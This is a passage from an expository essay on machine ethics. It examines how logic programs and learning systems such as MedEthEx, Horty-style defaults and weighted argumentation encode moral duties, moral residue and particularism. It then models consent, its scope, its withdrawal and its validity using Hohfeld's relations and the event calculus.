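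In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection, and without it he will probably die. He has long held religious beliefs that forbid him to take medicine. On these scales, the scores are:

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Experts say the worker should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

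Anderson and colleagues gave MedEthEx four such cases with the experts' answers, and four negative examples made by swapping the two actions. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, to learn when one action *supersedes* another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. Under the learned rule, the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or violate beneficence severely.

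There are 18 possible cases, because the decision is either fully autonomous or not, and accepting it can violate each of the other two duties severely, somewhat or not at all (2 × 3 × 3). Under the rule, the worker should accept the decision in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous, and in two of the others. In the remaining seven, the worker should try again. If the man with the infection had refused the antibiotic because of a false rumour about its safety, his autonomy score would be +1, and the worker should try again.

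Four cases are enough to learn 18 answers partly because the answer to one case can imply the answers to others. If a fully autonomous refusal stands even when the patient will die as a result, it presumably also stands when less is at stake, so the antibiotic case alone determines half of the answers.

Would it be simpler to give each duty a weight and add up the scores? A survey by Dyoub and colleagues describes MedEthEx as working this way, but Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express the relations between duties. We can check this for their rule. Let the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy be n, b and a, all positive. In the antibiotic case, accepting must have the higher total:

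2a − 2n − 2b > −a + 2n + 2b, so 3a > 4n + 4b.

When a refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting it would cause slight harm, and beneficence isn't involved, the rule is to try again. This requires n − a > a − n, which means n > a. But then 4n is more than 4a, so 3a cannot exceed 4n + 4b, and no choice of weights gives both answers. Moving from partial to full autonomy adds only one point to the score, but it changes what the other duties can outweigh.

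Much of the moral judgement goes into assigning the scores. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Deciding whether a long-held religious belief is a value or an irrational fear is arguably most of the dilemma. MedEthEx asks questions to help with the scoring, but the user still has to make these judgements to answer them. It can also learn only from cases on which experts agree, so it gives the least help where they disagree, and those are the conflicts people most want settled.

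The Andersons later generalized the method. Their website, Machine Ethics, describes finding the relevant features and duties from agreed cases, rather than from a textbook list, and then deriving a principle that balances the duties. *GENETH* describes their system GenEth, which links each clause of a learned principle to the cases that produced it. The system can therefore justify an action by citing those cases, much as a lawyer cites precedents. The cited cases show that experts once gave a similar verdict, but not why.

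### A robot whose rules change

Programs can also change their moral rules as they run. In an example by Saptawijaya and Pereira, a robot must rescue a princess from a castle by defeating one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja:

```
survive_from(G) ← utility(G, V), V > 0.6.
utility(spider, 0.4).
utility(ninja, 0.7).
save_princess ← guard(G), fight(G), survive_from(G).
save_princess ← guard(G), fight(G).
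```

They call the fourth rule "utilitarian" and the last one "knight", and each has a name that lets the program switch it on or off. The story then runs in four versions:

1. With both rules off, the robot has no intention of saving the princess.
2. With the utilitarian rule on, it fights the ninja, because it would not survive the spider.
3. The princess objects to killing a human, following what they call a "Gandhi" rule, and adds the condition that the robot must not fight the ninja. Its utilitarian rule rules out the spider, so it gives up.
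4. She insists on being saved at any cost and switches on the knight rule. The robot fights the spider and dies.

The label "utilitarian" is loose, since the rule considers only the robot's own survival. The example is still useful because nobody rewrites the rules between versions, and the program can report which of them led to its choice. But the program does not assess whether the princess was right to impose her rules, and she can impose any rule she likes. It would also accept a rule against fighting ninjas if the ninja switched it on.

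### Reasons as defaults

The philosopher John Horty has a more systematic theory of how reasons defeat one another. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, summarizes the theory and builds a learning agent on it. A *default* is a defeasible rule that links a fact to what that fact is a reason for. In Ana's case, one default links her promise to meeting Ben, and another links Carl's injury to helping him. She cannot do both, and the second default has higher priority.

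To decide what Ana ought to do, we guess a set of defaults for her to act on and test each default against it:

- A default is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the guessed set.
- It is *conflicted* if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered default with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A guess is correct if it contains exactly the binding defaults, a test similar to the one for an answer set. The guess "help Carl" passes because the promise is both conflicted and defeated, while "meet Ben" fails because Carl's injury defeats the promise.

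Without a priority between the two defaults, both guesses pass. Horty offers two readings. On the *conflict* account, Ana ought to meet Ben and also ought to help Carl, although she can't do both. On the *disjunctive* account, she ought to do one or the other. (Dargasz's summary swaps these names.) Priorities can also be conclusions of defaults, so a fact such as "Carl is bleeding heavily" can be a reason to rank helping him above keeping the promise. A program can then show the reasons for its ranking as well as for its choices.

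The definition of defeat has the odd consequence that a triggered default can defeat another even when something else defeats the first. Suppose a child is drowning in a fountain outside the café, and saving the child has the highest priority. Ana cannot save the child and also help Carl, who is lying some way off, but she could save the child and then meet Ben. Carl's injury still defeats her promise to meet Ben, so the theory implies that she has no duty to meet him, even though she could still do so.

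Horty's priorities compare defaults one at a time, so no number of weaker reasons can together beat a stronger one. Hatschka and colleagues use weights, so weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one. If three lesser duties have weight k each and a greater one has weight 3k, breaking all three is as bad as breaking the greater one.

Dargasz's agent is a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. There may be a person on the bridge, whom the robot could push into the river, and another in the water, who will drown without help. The robot starts without moral reasons. If it ignores someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a default rule. The judge can teach it priorities in the same way. A filter on the robot's moves can enforce the duty not to push anyone, but the robot has to learn by practice how to rescue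 people.

In experiments, the robot learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them. But Dargasz's description of the situation has one condition for "someone is on the bridge" and one for "someone is drowning", so the priority between them is the same whether one person is drowning or five. Dargasz suggests that a robot that learns to put rescue first is arguably justified in pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, but many people would disagree. The default theory shows which ranking the robot used, but the quality of that ranking depends on the judge.

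### Arguments that attack each other

Argumentation systems also start from conflict, but they can present several answers instead of choosing one. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, apply this to a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. They treat "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently" as assumptions that arguments can attack. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

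```
give           ← risk, act_beneficently.
dont_give      ← refuses, respect_autonomy.
not_autonomy   ← give, refuses.
not_beneficent ← dont_give, risk.
```

Giving the medicine despite the refusal attacks the assumption of autonomy, and withholding it despite the risk attacks the assumption of beneficence. The ASP program finds two acceptable positions, one for each principle. If the patient doesn't refuse, the program finds one position that satisfies both.

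Weights then give some guidance. Baldi and colleagues deliberately assign them to the facts rather than the principles. In their example, the risk of physical harm has weight 7 and the patient's reluctance has weight 9. An argument is only as strong as its weakest part, so each principle attacks the other with strength 7. A user who tolerates an inconsistency of 7 can therefore accept both principles, but then the program recommends both giving the medicine and not giving it. More usefully, "give" has weight 7 and "don't give" has weight 9, so the system slightly favours not giving it, though a person can overrule this.

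This comparison puts a patient's reluctance and his risk of harm on a single scale. Scoring reluctance more cautiously, at 6, would change the advice. Choosing a scale for the facts therefore in effect weights the principles, which Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The patient also has severely reduced mental capacity. In their system, this raises the estimated risk but does not weaken the refusal. In MedEthEx, it would presumably make the refusal less than fully autonomous, in which case the worker should try again to persuade him. The two systems' advice doesn't strictly conflict, since giving medicine against a patient's wishes goes further than trying to persuade him, but only MedEthEx counts the patient's reduced capacity against his refusal.

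*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets arguments from different moral theories attack each other. In one example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He can wait, with a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he takes it, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies, and 10% that both die.

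In one method, the agent imagines looking back on its choice from each possible outcome. An outcome is open to criticism if it violates a moral theory that an outcome of another action would not have violated, and if the chosen action was more likely than the other to violate that theory. The agent picks the action least likely to lead to an outcome that is open to criticism.

We can apply this to Hal with two theories of equal rank, one that counts any death as a violation and one that counts theft. Waiting leads to a death with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and taking the insulin leads to at least one death with probability 0.4. If Hal waits and dies, he can be criticized for not taking the insulin, so waiting scores 0.84. If he takes it, he has stolen however things turn out, so taking it scores 1. The method selects waiting, and would do so even if waiting were 99% certain to kill him,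 because a certain violation, however small, always scores higher than an uncertain one.

To avoid this, the people responsible for the system can rank the theory about deaths above the one about theft. Kolker and colleagues allow such a ranking but leave the choice to those people, who must still judge which duty takes priority, as they must in Ross's account.

### Exceptions that need justifying

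In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an exception to a principle needs its own justification. This seems well suited to programs in which arguments defeat one another. Saptawijaya and Pereira see this pattern in several of their examples. In their jury program, new evidence can defeat a guilty verdict, and the princess and the robot challenge each other's rules. In the foggy version of Loop, Hank can appeal to triple effect as an exception to double effect once the fog lifts.

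Logic programs represent the structure of such an exchange well, since a programmer can add a further rule specifying what justifies each exception. Double effect is a little odd as an illustration of Scanlon's view, though, because he argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the doctrine's appeal is an illusion.

The main omission is Scanlon's test for the principles themselves. On his view, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. None of these programs checks whether anyone could reasonably reject triple effect, or the princess's demand that the robot save her at any cost. The programmer or a character in the story supplies the principle, and the program applies it.

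A program could attempt part of the test. Suppose someone may reject a principle if it burdens her more than some alternative would burden anybody:

```
rejectable(P) ← burden(P, X, U), alternative(P, Q), not as_bad(Q, U).
as_bad(Q, U)  ← burden(_, _, U), burden(Q, Y, V), V >= U.
```

Comparing individuals' burdens works for small sacrifices. If a principle lets people walk past someone who is drowning, the drowning person can reject it, because a duty to throw a rope burdens nobody nearly as much. In Bystander, however, one man dies under a principle that permits Hank to throw the switch, and five people die under a principle that forbids it. Each of them would bear the same burden, so nobody can reject either principle, and the program doesn't determine what Hank should do. Scanlon thinks the greater number can break such a tie, but the program would need another rule for that. Footbridge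 involves the same burdens, so the program would treat shoving the man the same way as throwing the switch.

The word "reasonably" is harder to encode than the arithmetic. People object to a principle because they lose something under it or because it is unfair or demeaning, and not all of these objections are reasonable. A bigot may sincerely feel burdened by a principle of equal treatment. The programmer has to decide whether to enter that burden as a fact, and in doing so decides most of what the test was supposed to settle.

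### What remains of an overridden duty

In Plato's dilemma, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues encode this with a weak constraint for each duty and give the duty to help the child higher priority. Another constraint rules out doing both. The program has one best answer set, in which she is obliged to help the child.

That is surely the right choice, but as with Jones's visit to his neighbours, the program concludes that she was not obliged to go to the dinner, and only the penalty shows that anything was lost. Ross thought that people in her position feel some compunction, though not shame, and have a duty to make it up to the person they let down. Philosophers call this remaining compunction and duty *moral residue*.

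The program in the last section that kept broken duties on record doesn't solve this. It would list the dinner as violated, just as it would if she had forgotten about it. A program can distinguish these cases by deriving prima facie duties first and settling conflicts afterwards:

```
prima_facie(meet) ← promised(meet).
prima_facie(help) ← emergency.
outweighed(X) ← prima_facie(X), duty(Y), clash(X, Y), stronger(Y, X).
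duty(X)       ← prima_facie(X), not outweighed(X).
make_up(X)    ← outweighed(X), -does(X).
```

When the child falls ill, the program derives that helping is her duty, that it outweighs the dinner, and that she should make it up to her friend. If she forgets the dinner, going is still her duty and nothing has outweighed it, so another rule can record a violation and require an apology. If her friend cancels, the programmer can make the cancellation an exception to the top rule, so she no longer has a duty to go.

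These rules also give the right answer about the child in the fountain, because a duty can outweigh another only if it has not itself been outweighed. Saving the child outweighs helping Carl, so helping Carl no longer outweighs the promise, and Ana should go on to meet Ben.

The last rule is probably too simple. The mother may owe her friend only a phone call, and she may owe a thief nothing if she breaks a promise to him to help his victim. The facts the program needs are ordinary, such as who was waiting and for how long, but somebody still has to stipulate which duties are stronger and which leave a residue when overridden.

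### When a reason changes direction

Ross assumed that a reason always counts on the same side. For him, a promise is always some reason to do what one promised, even when other reasons outweigh it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. He defends *particularism*, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, mainly by arguing that a consideration can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another.

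In one of Dancy's examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to give it back to her. Then you find out that she stole it from the library. Dancy thinks you now have no reason at all to return it to her, rather than some reason that is outweighed by a stronger reason to return it to the library. Pleasure can even count against something. The pleasure an outing would give people is usually a reason in its favour, but a crowd's pleasure at a public execution makes the event worse.

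The program for moral residue gives the wrong result about the book if the programmer treats it as a conflict of duties. It would conclude that the duty to the library outweighs the duty to the friend, and that you should make it up to her. The theft has to be an exception that stops the first duty from arising:

```
prima_facie(return(B, X)) ← borrowed(B, X), not stole(X, B).
```

This suggests that programmers can use a priority when something is still owed afterwards, because a stronger duty has outweighed the weaker one, and an exception when nothing is owed. The rule at the start, that Ana owes Ben the meeting unless there is an emergency, should therefore have been written with a priority instead of an exception, because Ben would reasonably expect at least an explanation.

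Horty's reply to Dancy is that reasons can behave in this way even if general principles determine them. He discusses another of Dancy's examples. That a thing looks red is normally a reason to think it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The same appearance is now a reason to think the thing is blue. Horty writes this with defaults, and a logic program can do much the same:

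```
red      ← looks_red, not excluded.
excluded ← drug.
blue     ← looks_red, drug.
```

The three rules are general and never change, yet "looks red" supports opposite conclusions depending on whether you have taken the drug. A programmer could treat pleasure similarly, with one rule for ordinary pleasure and another for pleasure in someone's suffering. So the fact that reasons change direction doesn't mean there are no principles. Dancy's argument works against Ross's principles, which give each consideration a fixed direction, but not against defaults.

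The same objection applies to MedEthEx, which assumes that a higher score for a duty always favours an action. If a prisoner has collapsed under torture and a doctor's treatment will let the interrogators continue, the improvement to his health seems to count against treating him, though it would normally be a reason to do so. The user could enter a negative score, but the program would then be relying on the user to identify the reversal.

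A particularist can still object to Horty's reply that nobody can finish the list of exceptions. A borrower perhaps need not return a book that her friend stole, but she may have to if he stole it from someone who had stolen it from him. Default negation makes this worse in one respect, because a program treats an exception that nobody has written down as one that doesn't exist. If the exception for stolen books is missing, the program will conclude with no sign of doubt that she must return the book. Many exceptions also depend on evaluative words such as "cruel" or "deserved", which themselves require moral judgements.

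A generalist can reply that people also learn exceptions, mostly from their mistakes. Dargasz's robot does this in a small way when the judge corrects it. But the judge must first recognize the exception in a particular case, and Dancy would say that recognizing it is the moral skill the rules were meant to replace.

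## Consent

Many exceptions to a duty depend on circumstances, such as a theft or an injury, but consent is an exception that one person deliberately makes for another. Ben wrongs Ana if he drives off in her car, unless she has told him he may take it. Philosophers call the ability to change duties by such an act a normative power, whether the act removes a duty, as consent does, or creates one, as a promise does.

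Consent removes only a duty owed to the person who gives it. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of borrowing a friend's car to catch a flight. If the friend consents, taking the car no longer violates the friend's right, but it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family needs the car. A program should therefore derive from the friend's consent only that the borrower doesn't wrong the friend, not that taking the car is permissible. In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig denies that consent changes what is permissible at all, partly because the other reasons for and against the act existed before anybody consented. Recording whom each duty is owed to partly answers this objection, because those other reasons stay in the program.

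### Hohfeld's relations

In 1913, the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld sorted legal relations between people into four pairs of positions. Whenever one person holds the first position in a pair, another person holds the second.

| One person has | The other has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Ana has a claim that Ben leave her car alone, so he has a duty to her to do so. |
| a privilege | no claim | After Ana consents, Ben is free to take the car, and she has no claim that he leave it. |
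| a power | a liability | Ana can end Ben's duty, so his position can change at her word. |
| an immunity | no power | Carl cannot end Ben's duty to Ana, so she is immune to Carl's attempts. |

In the passage that *Hohfeld on Rights* reprints, Hohfeld called formal definitions of these relations "always unsatisfactory, if not altogether useless", and preferred to explain them by examples. Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, define them formally all the same. They rank possible worlds by how well they satisfy one person's duties to another, and somebody has a duty if he fulfils it in all the best worlds. Legal acts have preconditions, effects and a ranking of their own. An update replaces each world w by pairs (w, a), one for every act a whose precondition w meets, and ranks the pairs as follows:

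(w, a) ≤ (v, b) if a < b, or if a and b rank equally and w ≤ v.

The ranking of the acts takes priority over the old ranking of the worlds. If neither act ranks at least as high as the other, the two worlds are no longer comparable.

On this account, a person has a power over a duty if one of the acts open to her would create or end it. Other people have an immunity if none of her acts would change the duty. Ana has a power over Ben's duty because her consent would end it.

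In Dong and Roy's example, a driver named Ivy has parked without displaying a permit. She owes no fine until John, a parking officer, confirms the violation. John's act makes "Ivy pays a fine" true in the world where she has parked illegally, and cuts that world off from the others. Because that world is now the best one available from itself, the fine becomes obligatory, but so does everything else that is true there, including parking without a permit. Dong and Roy acknowledge this odd result and trace it to their treatment of conditional duties.

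John's superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket, but under Dong and Roy's own rule this restores only part of the original situation, although they say it restores all of it. Mary's acts remove the fine, but those acts are not ranked against each other, so they cannot make the worlds comparable again. The city therefore does not regain its claim that Ivy display a permit. A logic program handles cancellation more easily because it need not delete the duty in the first place.

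The logic is better at separating what somebody *can* do from what she *may* do. A person can have the power to bring about a legal change without having permission to do so, although some earlier theories defined a power as such a permission. For example, if an agent is told to spend no more than 500 euros and buys goods for 600 in her employer's name, the sale is normally valid under German law. The employer owes the shop 600 euros, even though the agent was not permitted to make the purchase. Consent can work the same way. If Ana has promised her sister not to lend the car to anyone, she breaks her promise by lending it to Ben, but Ben still has her consent.

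### What counts as consenting

Philosophers disagree about what Ana has to do to exercise this power. She may only need to waive her claim in her own mind, or only to signal consent, or both. A programmer can express each view by choosing one of these rules:

```
consents(X, Y, A, T) ← waives(X, Y, A, T).
consents(X, Y, A, T) ← signals(X, Y, A, T).
consents(X, Y, A, T) ← waives(X, Y, A, T), signals(X, Y, A, T).
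```

Hurtig defends the mental-state view with the case of two people who can communicate only by letter. One asks to stay at the other's house. The host reads the request on Monday and posts a welcoming reply that evening, which the guest reads on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks the host plainly consented on Monday. But the host also signalled his consent on Monday, so the case counts only against rules that require the guest to receive the signal. A better case for Hurtig's view is a paralysed patient who agrees to an operation but cannot tell the surgeon. She consents only under the top rule.

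Some philosophers have used comparisons to argue about whether consent must be communicated. Tom Dougherty argues that it must because promises must, while Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan reply that people can abandon property without telling anyone. Renzo objects that each side has assumed its conclusion by choosing its comparison. He starts from the purpose of the power to consent, which is to help people control their own lives. In his test case, a father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks that the son then doesn't steal, although his behaviour is still disrespectful. In his view, the consent is *defective* because the son took no notice of what his father wanted, and it leaves the son with a duty such as apologizing or making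 amends.

A program that people use has to rely mostly on signals, because it cannot observe what anyone silently waives. Those signals also need interpretation. *eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that a raised arm is a request to ask a question in a classroom and a bid at an auction.

### Facebook's photo tags

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2025) treats consent as requiring both a state of mind and an act. It represents an instance of consent as a tuple ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩, in which G gives R consent to do the act t, g is R's stated goal, and N is a set of norms they agree on. N normally contains an authorization, which lets R do t from the time one condition is met until another is met, and a commitment that R will achieve g after doing t.

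They want the model to meet four requirements:

- *Behaviour.* Creating consent takes an act. Someone who has silently given up on a suitcase at an airport has not consented to a stranger's taking it.
- *Uniqueness.* Consent covers a particular person, act, goal and set of norms. A change to any of them makes it a new consent.
- *Feasibility.* R must be able to achieve the goal. An owner who lets a friend ride a motorcycle that he knows is broken fails this requirement.
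- *Persistence.* Consent lasts until something ends it. A parent who lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep still consents.

Their main example comes from a public database of AI incidents. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for the faces in users' photos, and its initial version allegedly stored biometric data without consent, in violation of an Illinois law. In the model, the user gives consent, Facebook receives it, the act is scanning a photo, and the goal is suggesting a tag. The authorization begins when the user uploads the photo and ends if she deletes her account. One norm forbids Facebook to scan the photo, and another forbids it to store biometric data from the photo. The consent lifts only the ban on scanning, so storing the data remains a violation.

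An instance of consent can be in seven states:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | Facebook asks to scan a photo, both to suggest tags and to collect biometric data. |
| Deferred | The user agrees only to the tags, and Facebook rejects that condition. |
| Active | Facebook accepts the condition. |
| Unrealised | The user deletes her account before the scan. |
| Renegotiate | The user changes her settings before the scan. |
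| Honoured | Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag. |
| Violated | Facebook scans the photo and suggests no tag. |

The commitment needs a deadline because the model counts it as broken in any state where the photo has been scanned and the tag has not yet appeared. If a monitor checks in the second between the two, it records a violation, and the model has no way out of the "violated" state.

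An instance of consent can end as "honoured" despite a violation, because the monitoring procedure checks only the norms in N. If N contains just the authorization and the commitment, the instance still ends as honoured when Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and also stores the biometric data. Somebody has to check the separate ban on storing data to find the violation. The model allows the parties to prevent this by adding an explicit prohibition to N.

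The model also assumes that each resource belongs to one person. A photo belongs to the user who uploads it, even though it may also show her friends. Singh (2022) concludes in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that a program sharing a group picture needs the consent of everyone in it. Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership to later work.

### A consent program

The event calculus can express most of this model in three rules. X gives the consent, Y receives it, A is the act and P is its purpose:

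```
initiated(permission(X, Y, A, P), T)  ← consents(X, Y, A, P, T).
terminated(permission(X, Y, A, P), T) ← withdraws(X, Y, A, P, T).
wrongs(Y, X, A, T) ← does(Y, A, P, T), claim(X, Y, A),
                     not holds(permission(X, Y, A, P), T).
```

Suppose Ana consents at nine to Ben's driving her car to the airport, and withdraws her consent at noon. The permission holds from ten until noon, so Ben wrongs her if he drives at one but not if he drives at eleven. Her withdrawal doesn't make the drive at eleven wrong, just as withdrawing consent under European data protection law doesn't make earlier data processing unlawful. Ana's claim remains in the program throughout, so the program needs no further rule to restore Ben's duty when she withdraws her consent.

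The program needs information about which claims people have. It can infer Ana's claim from the fact that she owns the car, but ownership is itself a bundle of claims and powers, so somebody has to stipulate who owns what.

With these rules alone, consent can last too long. If Ana never withdraws hers, Ben is permitted to keep driving to the airport indefinitely. If she meant a single trip, the programmer has to add a rule that the trip ends the permission.

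eFLINT, a language that van Binsbergen and colleagues based on Hohfeld's relations, works similarly. An act called "give-consent" creates a record that links a person, a company and a purpose. The company may collect the person's data only if there is a matching record and the data are accurate for that purpose. In their example, people can give consent whenever they have not already given it, even if the company lied to them.

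### When nobody answers

Now suppose Ben texts Ana to ask for the car and she doesn't reply. Under the rules above, he has no permission. A programmer might have written this instead:

```
may(Y, A, T) ← asked(Y, X, A, T), not refused(X, Y, A, T).
```

The program now treats Ana's silence as permission for Ben to borrow her car, though her phone may have been off. This is only a weak permission, and borrowing a car requires a strong one. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) keeps the two separate by applying a rule that has a permission among its conditions only when the program explicitly derives that permission. Similarly, under European data law, silence or a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

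Silence may not mean consent, even when the person is present. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes a taxi driver who takes an unusual route through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma. She says nothing. The driver might have a legal defence, because he could reasonably believe that she agreed. But if she is closing her eyes or turning away from the window, he should probably offer another route. A program that checks only for a refusal would miss these signs.

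There are also cases where silence should not prevent action. An unconscious patient needs an operation to survive and cannot answer, so a rule that demands consent would let her die. Here the default seems right:

```
may_treat(P, A, T) ← needs_urgently(P, A, T), unconscious(P, T),
                     not holds(refusal(P, A), T).
```

The rule that lets doctors operate on an unconscious patient without asking her doesn't apply if she refused the operation while awake, because her refusal persists as a condition in the event calculus. The rule also stops applying when she wakes up, and the doctors then have to ask her. Requiring proof that she never refused would be too strict, because she could die while the doctors looked for it. They should still check her wallet for a card that records a refusal.

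Sarathy and colleagues call this *presumed consent*. The person acting knows that the other has not consented, but reasonably believes that she would if he could ask. Their example is a bystander who breaks a child's arm by pushing him out of the way of traffic. The rule for the patient is only a rough substitute for this test. If her family is sure that she would refuse the operation, the doctors have reason to hesitate even though she never said so. The rule concludes "may_treat" rather than "permission" so that nobody can later cite a consent she never gave to justify something else, such as using her in a study.

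### A different purpose and a lost message

If Ben uses the car to move a piano instead of driving to the airport, the program finds no permission for that purpose and derives that he wrongs Ana. This only requires comparing two terms, not making a moral judgement. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes the general point that consent in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. A programmer can add other limits to a permission in the same way. For robots, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records the kinds of act a permission covers, the place, the period, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. The robot may do so only if someone has said it can.

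The comparison depends on how well the purpose is described. If Ana agreed to "errands", somebody has to decide whether a piano counts as an errand. Often people state no purpose at all. Sarathy and colleagues describe a head waiter who says "may I?" to a guest. The guest holds out his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. If the waiter searched him instead, he would go beyond what the guest had agreed to, but at an airport checkpoint the same words and gesture might well mean consent to a search.

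Suppose next that Ana withdraws her consent by text at noon, but the message doesn't arrive, and Ben drives to the airport at one. The program says that he wrongs her. That seems harsh until we separate two questions, as Alexander does in a distinction that Singh reports. *Wrongdoing* depends on whether there was consent, and *culpability* on whether the person believed there was:

```
culpable(Y, X, A, T) ← does(Y, A, P, T), claim(X, Y, A),
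                       not believes(Y, permission(X, Y, A, P), T).
```

Ben wrongs Ana but is not culpable. On Renzo's view, the son who took his father's money is culpable but did not commit the wrong of theft, because his father silently consented. The rule that excuses Ben should probably require a *reasonable* belief, or he could escape blame by switching off his phone as soon as he had the car keys.

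A programmer could instead let the permission end only when Ben learns of the withdrawal. Apeiron and colleagues lean toward this rule, requiring an act to revoke consent so that neither party can change it without the other's knowledge. This is reasonable for cars, because Ana can keep calling and Ben needs to be able to plan. It is much less convincing for a patient who changes her mind about an operation while the surgeon is out of earshot. Either rule makes the timing easy to derive, but the choice between them determines who bears the risk of a lost message.

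Consent is harder to withdraw when a longer chain of software agents has relied on it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when one agent passes a task to another, the second may keep acting on consent that has been withdrawn, and later recipients may already have stored the data. Ending a permission doesn't remove those stored copies, so the program needs another rule that creates a duty to delete them. *Anumati* (2026), a protocol for consent between software agents, includes a "stale" state for consent that needs renewing. If an agent's capabilities change, other agents cannot use its skills until they consent again.

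### Valid consent

The program now handles scope, timing and withdrawal by general rules, but it accepts any act of consent, however somebody obtained it. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research on human beings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent, including that the person is free from coercion, has true and complete beliefs, is mentally fit, and has not been misled by whoever receives the consent. It is easy to add such conditions to the rule that starts a permission:

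```
initiated(permission(X, Y, A, P), T) ← consents(X, Y, A, P, T),
     competent(X, A, T), not deceived(X, Y, A, P),
     not coerced(X, Y, A, P).
```

Deriving them from other facts is much harder.

**Deception.** Ben borrows Ana's car and tells her he will return it by six, but he plans to keep it for a week. The program can decide whether the lie matters by checking whether she would have consented if she had known the truth. She wouldn't have, so her consent is invalid. But suppose Ben also lied about how he voted in the last election, and Ana would never have lent her car to someone who voted that way. By the same test, this lie invalidates her consent too, though it is far from obvious that it should. Somebody has to specify which lies concern what she agreed to. Singh's criterion that beliefs be complete is even stricter, since hardly anybody knows everything relevant to a decision.

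**Coercion.** If Ben threatens to break Ana's windows unless she lends him the car, her consent doesn't count. If he says that otherwise he won't lend her his flat in August, it does. A program that already contains duties can tell these cases apart:

```
coerced(X, Y, A, P) ← threatens(Y, X, B, A, P), forbidden(Y, B).
```

One rule is that a threat is coercive if and only if the person may not do what he threatens. Under this rule, Ben coerces Ana if he threatens to break her windows, but not if he threatens to keep his flat to himself. The rule fails for blackmail, because Ben might be free to tell Ana's husband about her affair, yet he still coerces her if he threatens to do so. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty, 2020) points out that people can also be afraid of how someone would react to a refusal even if he has made no threat. But counting all fear as coercion would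 go too far, because patients often agree to surgery out of fear of their illness.

Law can make some of these conditions more precise. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) breaks European data law's requirement that consent be "freely given" into smaller parts. One part concerns organizations with power over the person, usually public authorities and employers. They must show that refusing costs her nothing. Slightly simplified, this uses both kinds of negation:

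```
free(C) ← not imbalance(C), not detriment(C), not bundled(C).
free(C) ← imbalance(C), -detriment(C), not bundled(C).
```

Consent is "bundled" here if the person had to accept other terms as well. An employer has to prove that refusing causes no detriment, whereas for an ordinary company it is enough that nobody can show one. Whether the organization is an employer is a plain fact, but whether there is a detriment is harder to decide. The law treats a worse service for those who refuse as a detriment, but not an incentive to consent. If a shop gives a discount to customers who share their data, whether it is rewarding consent or penalizing refusal depends on the normal price. This is the same problem of choosing a baseline that arose for harm.

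**Incapacity.** Competence is harder to check than a minimum age. Someone with mild dementia may be able to consent to a haircut but not to selling her house, so the rule has to specify the act. For adults, a programmer might replace "competent" with "not incompetent", so that nobody has to prove she is competent before lending a car. Incapacity can also begin after consent. The persistence rule keeps a permission in force while the person is unconscious, which is right for a patient under anaesthetic but wrong for sex, where someone who has fallen asleep can no longer change her mind.

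Whether a program could derive all these conditions from non-moral facts depends on the account of consent. *Consent in Clinical Research* (2018) describes the most influential account of valid consent to research as "non-moralized", because its conditions make no essential reference to the researcher's conduct in obtaining it. If that account is right, facts about what the person understood and what influenced her might be enough, though someone would still have to specify how much understanding is sufficient. But Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, excludes consent obtained by exploitation or an "unfair" bargaining advantage, which are moral notions. Simmons adds that the content must be acceptable, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. A program can store a list of unacceptable agreements, but it cannot work out which agreements belong on the list.

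### More than lifting a prohibition

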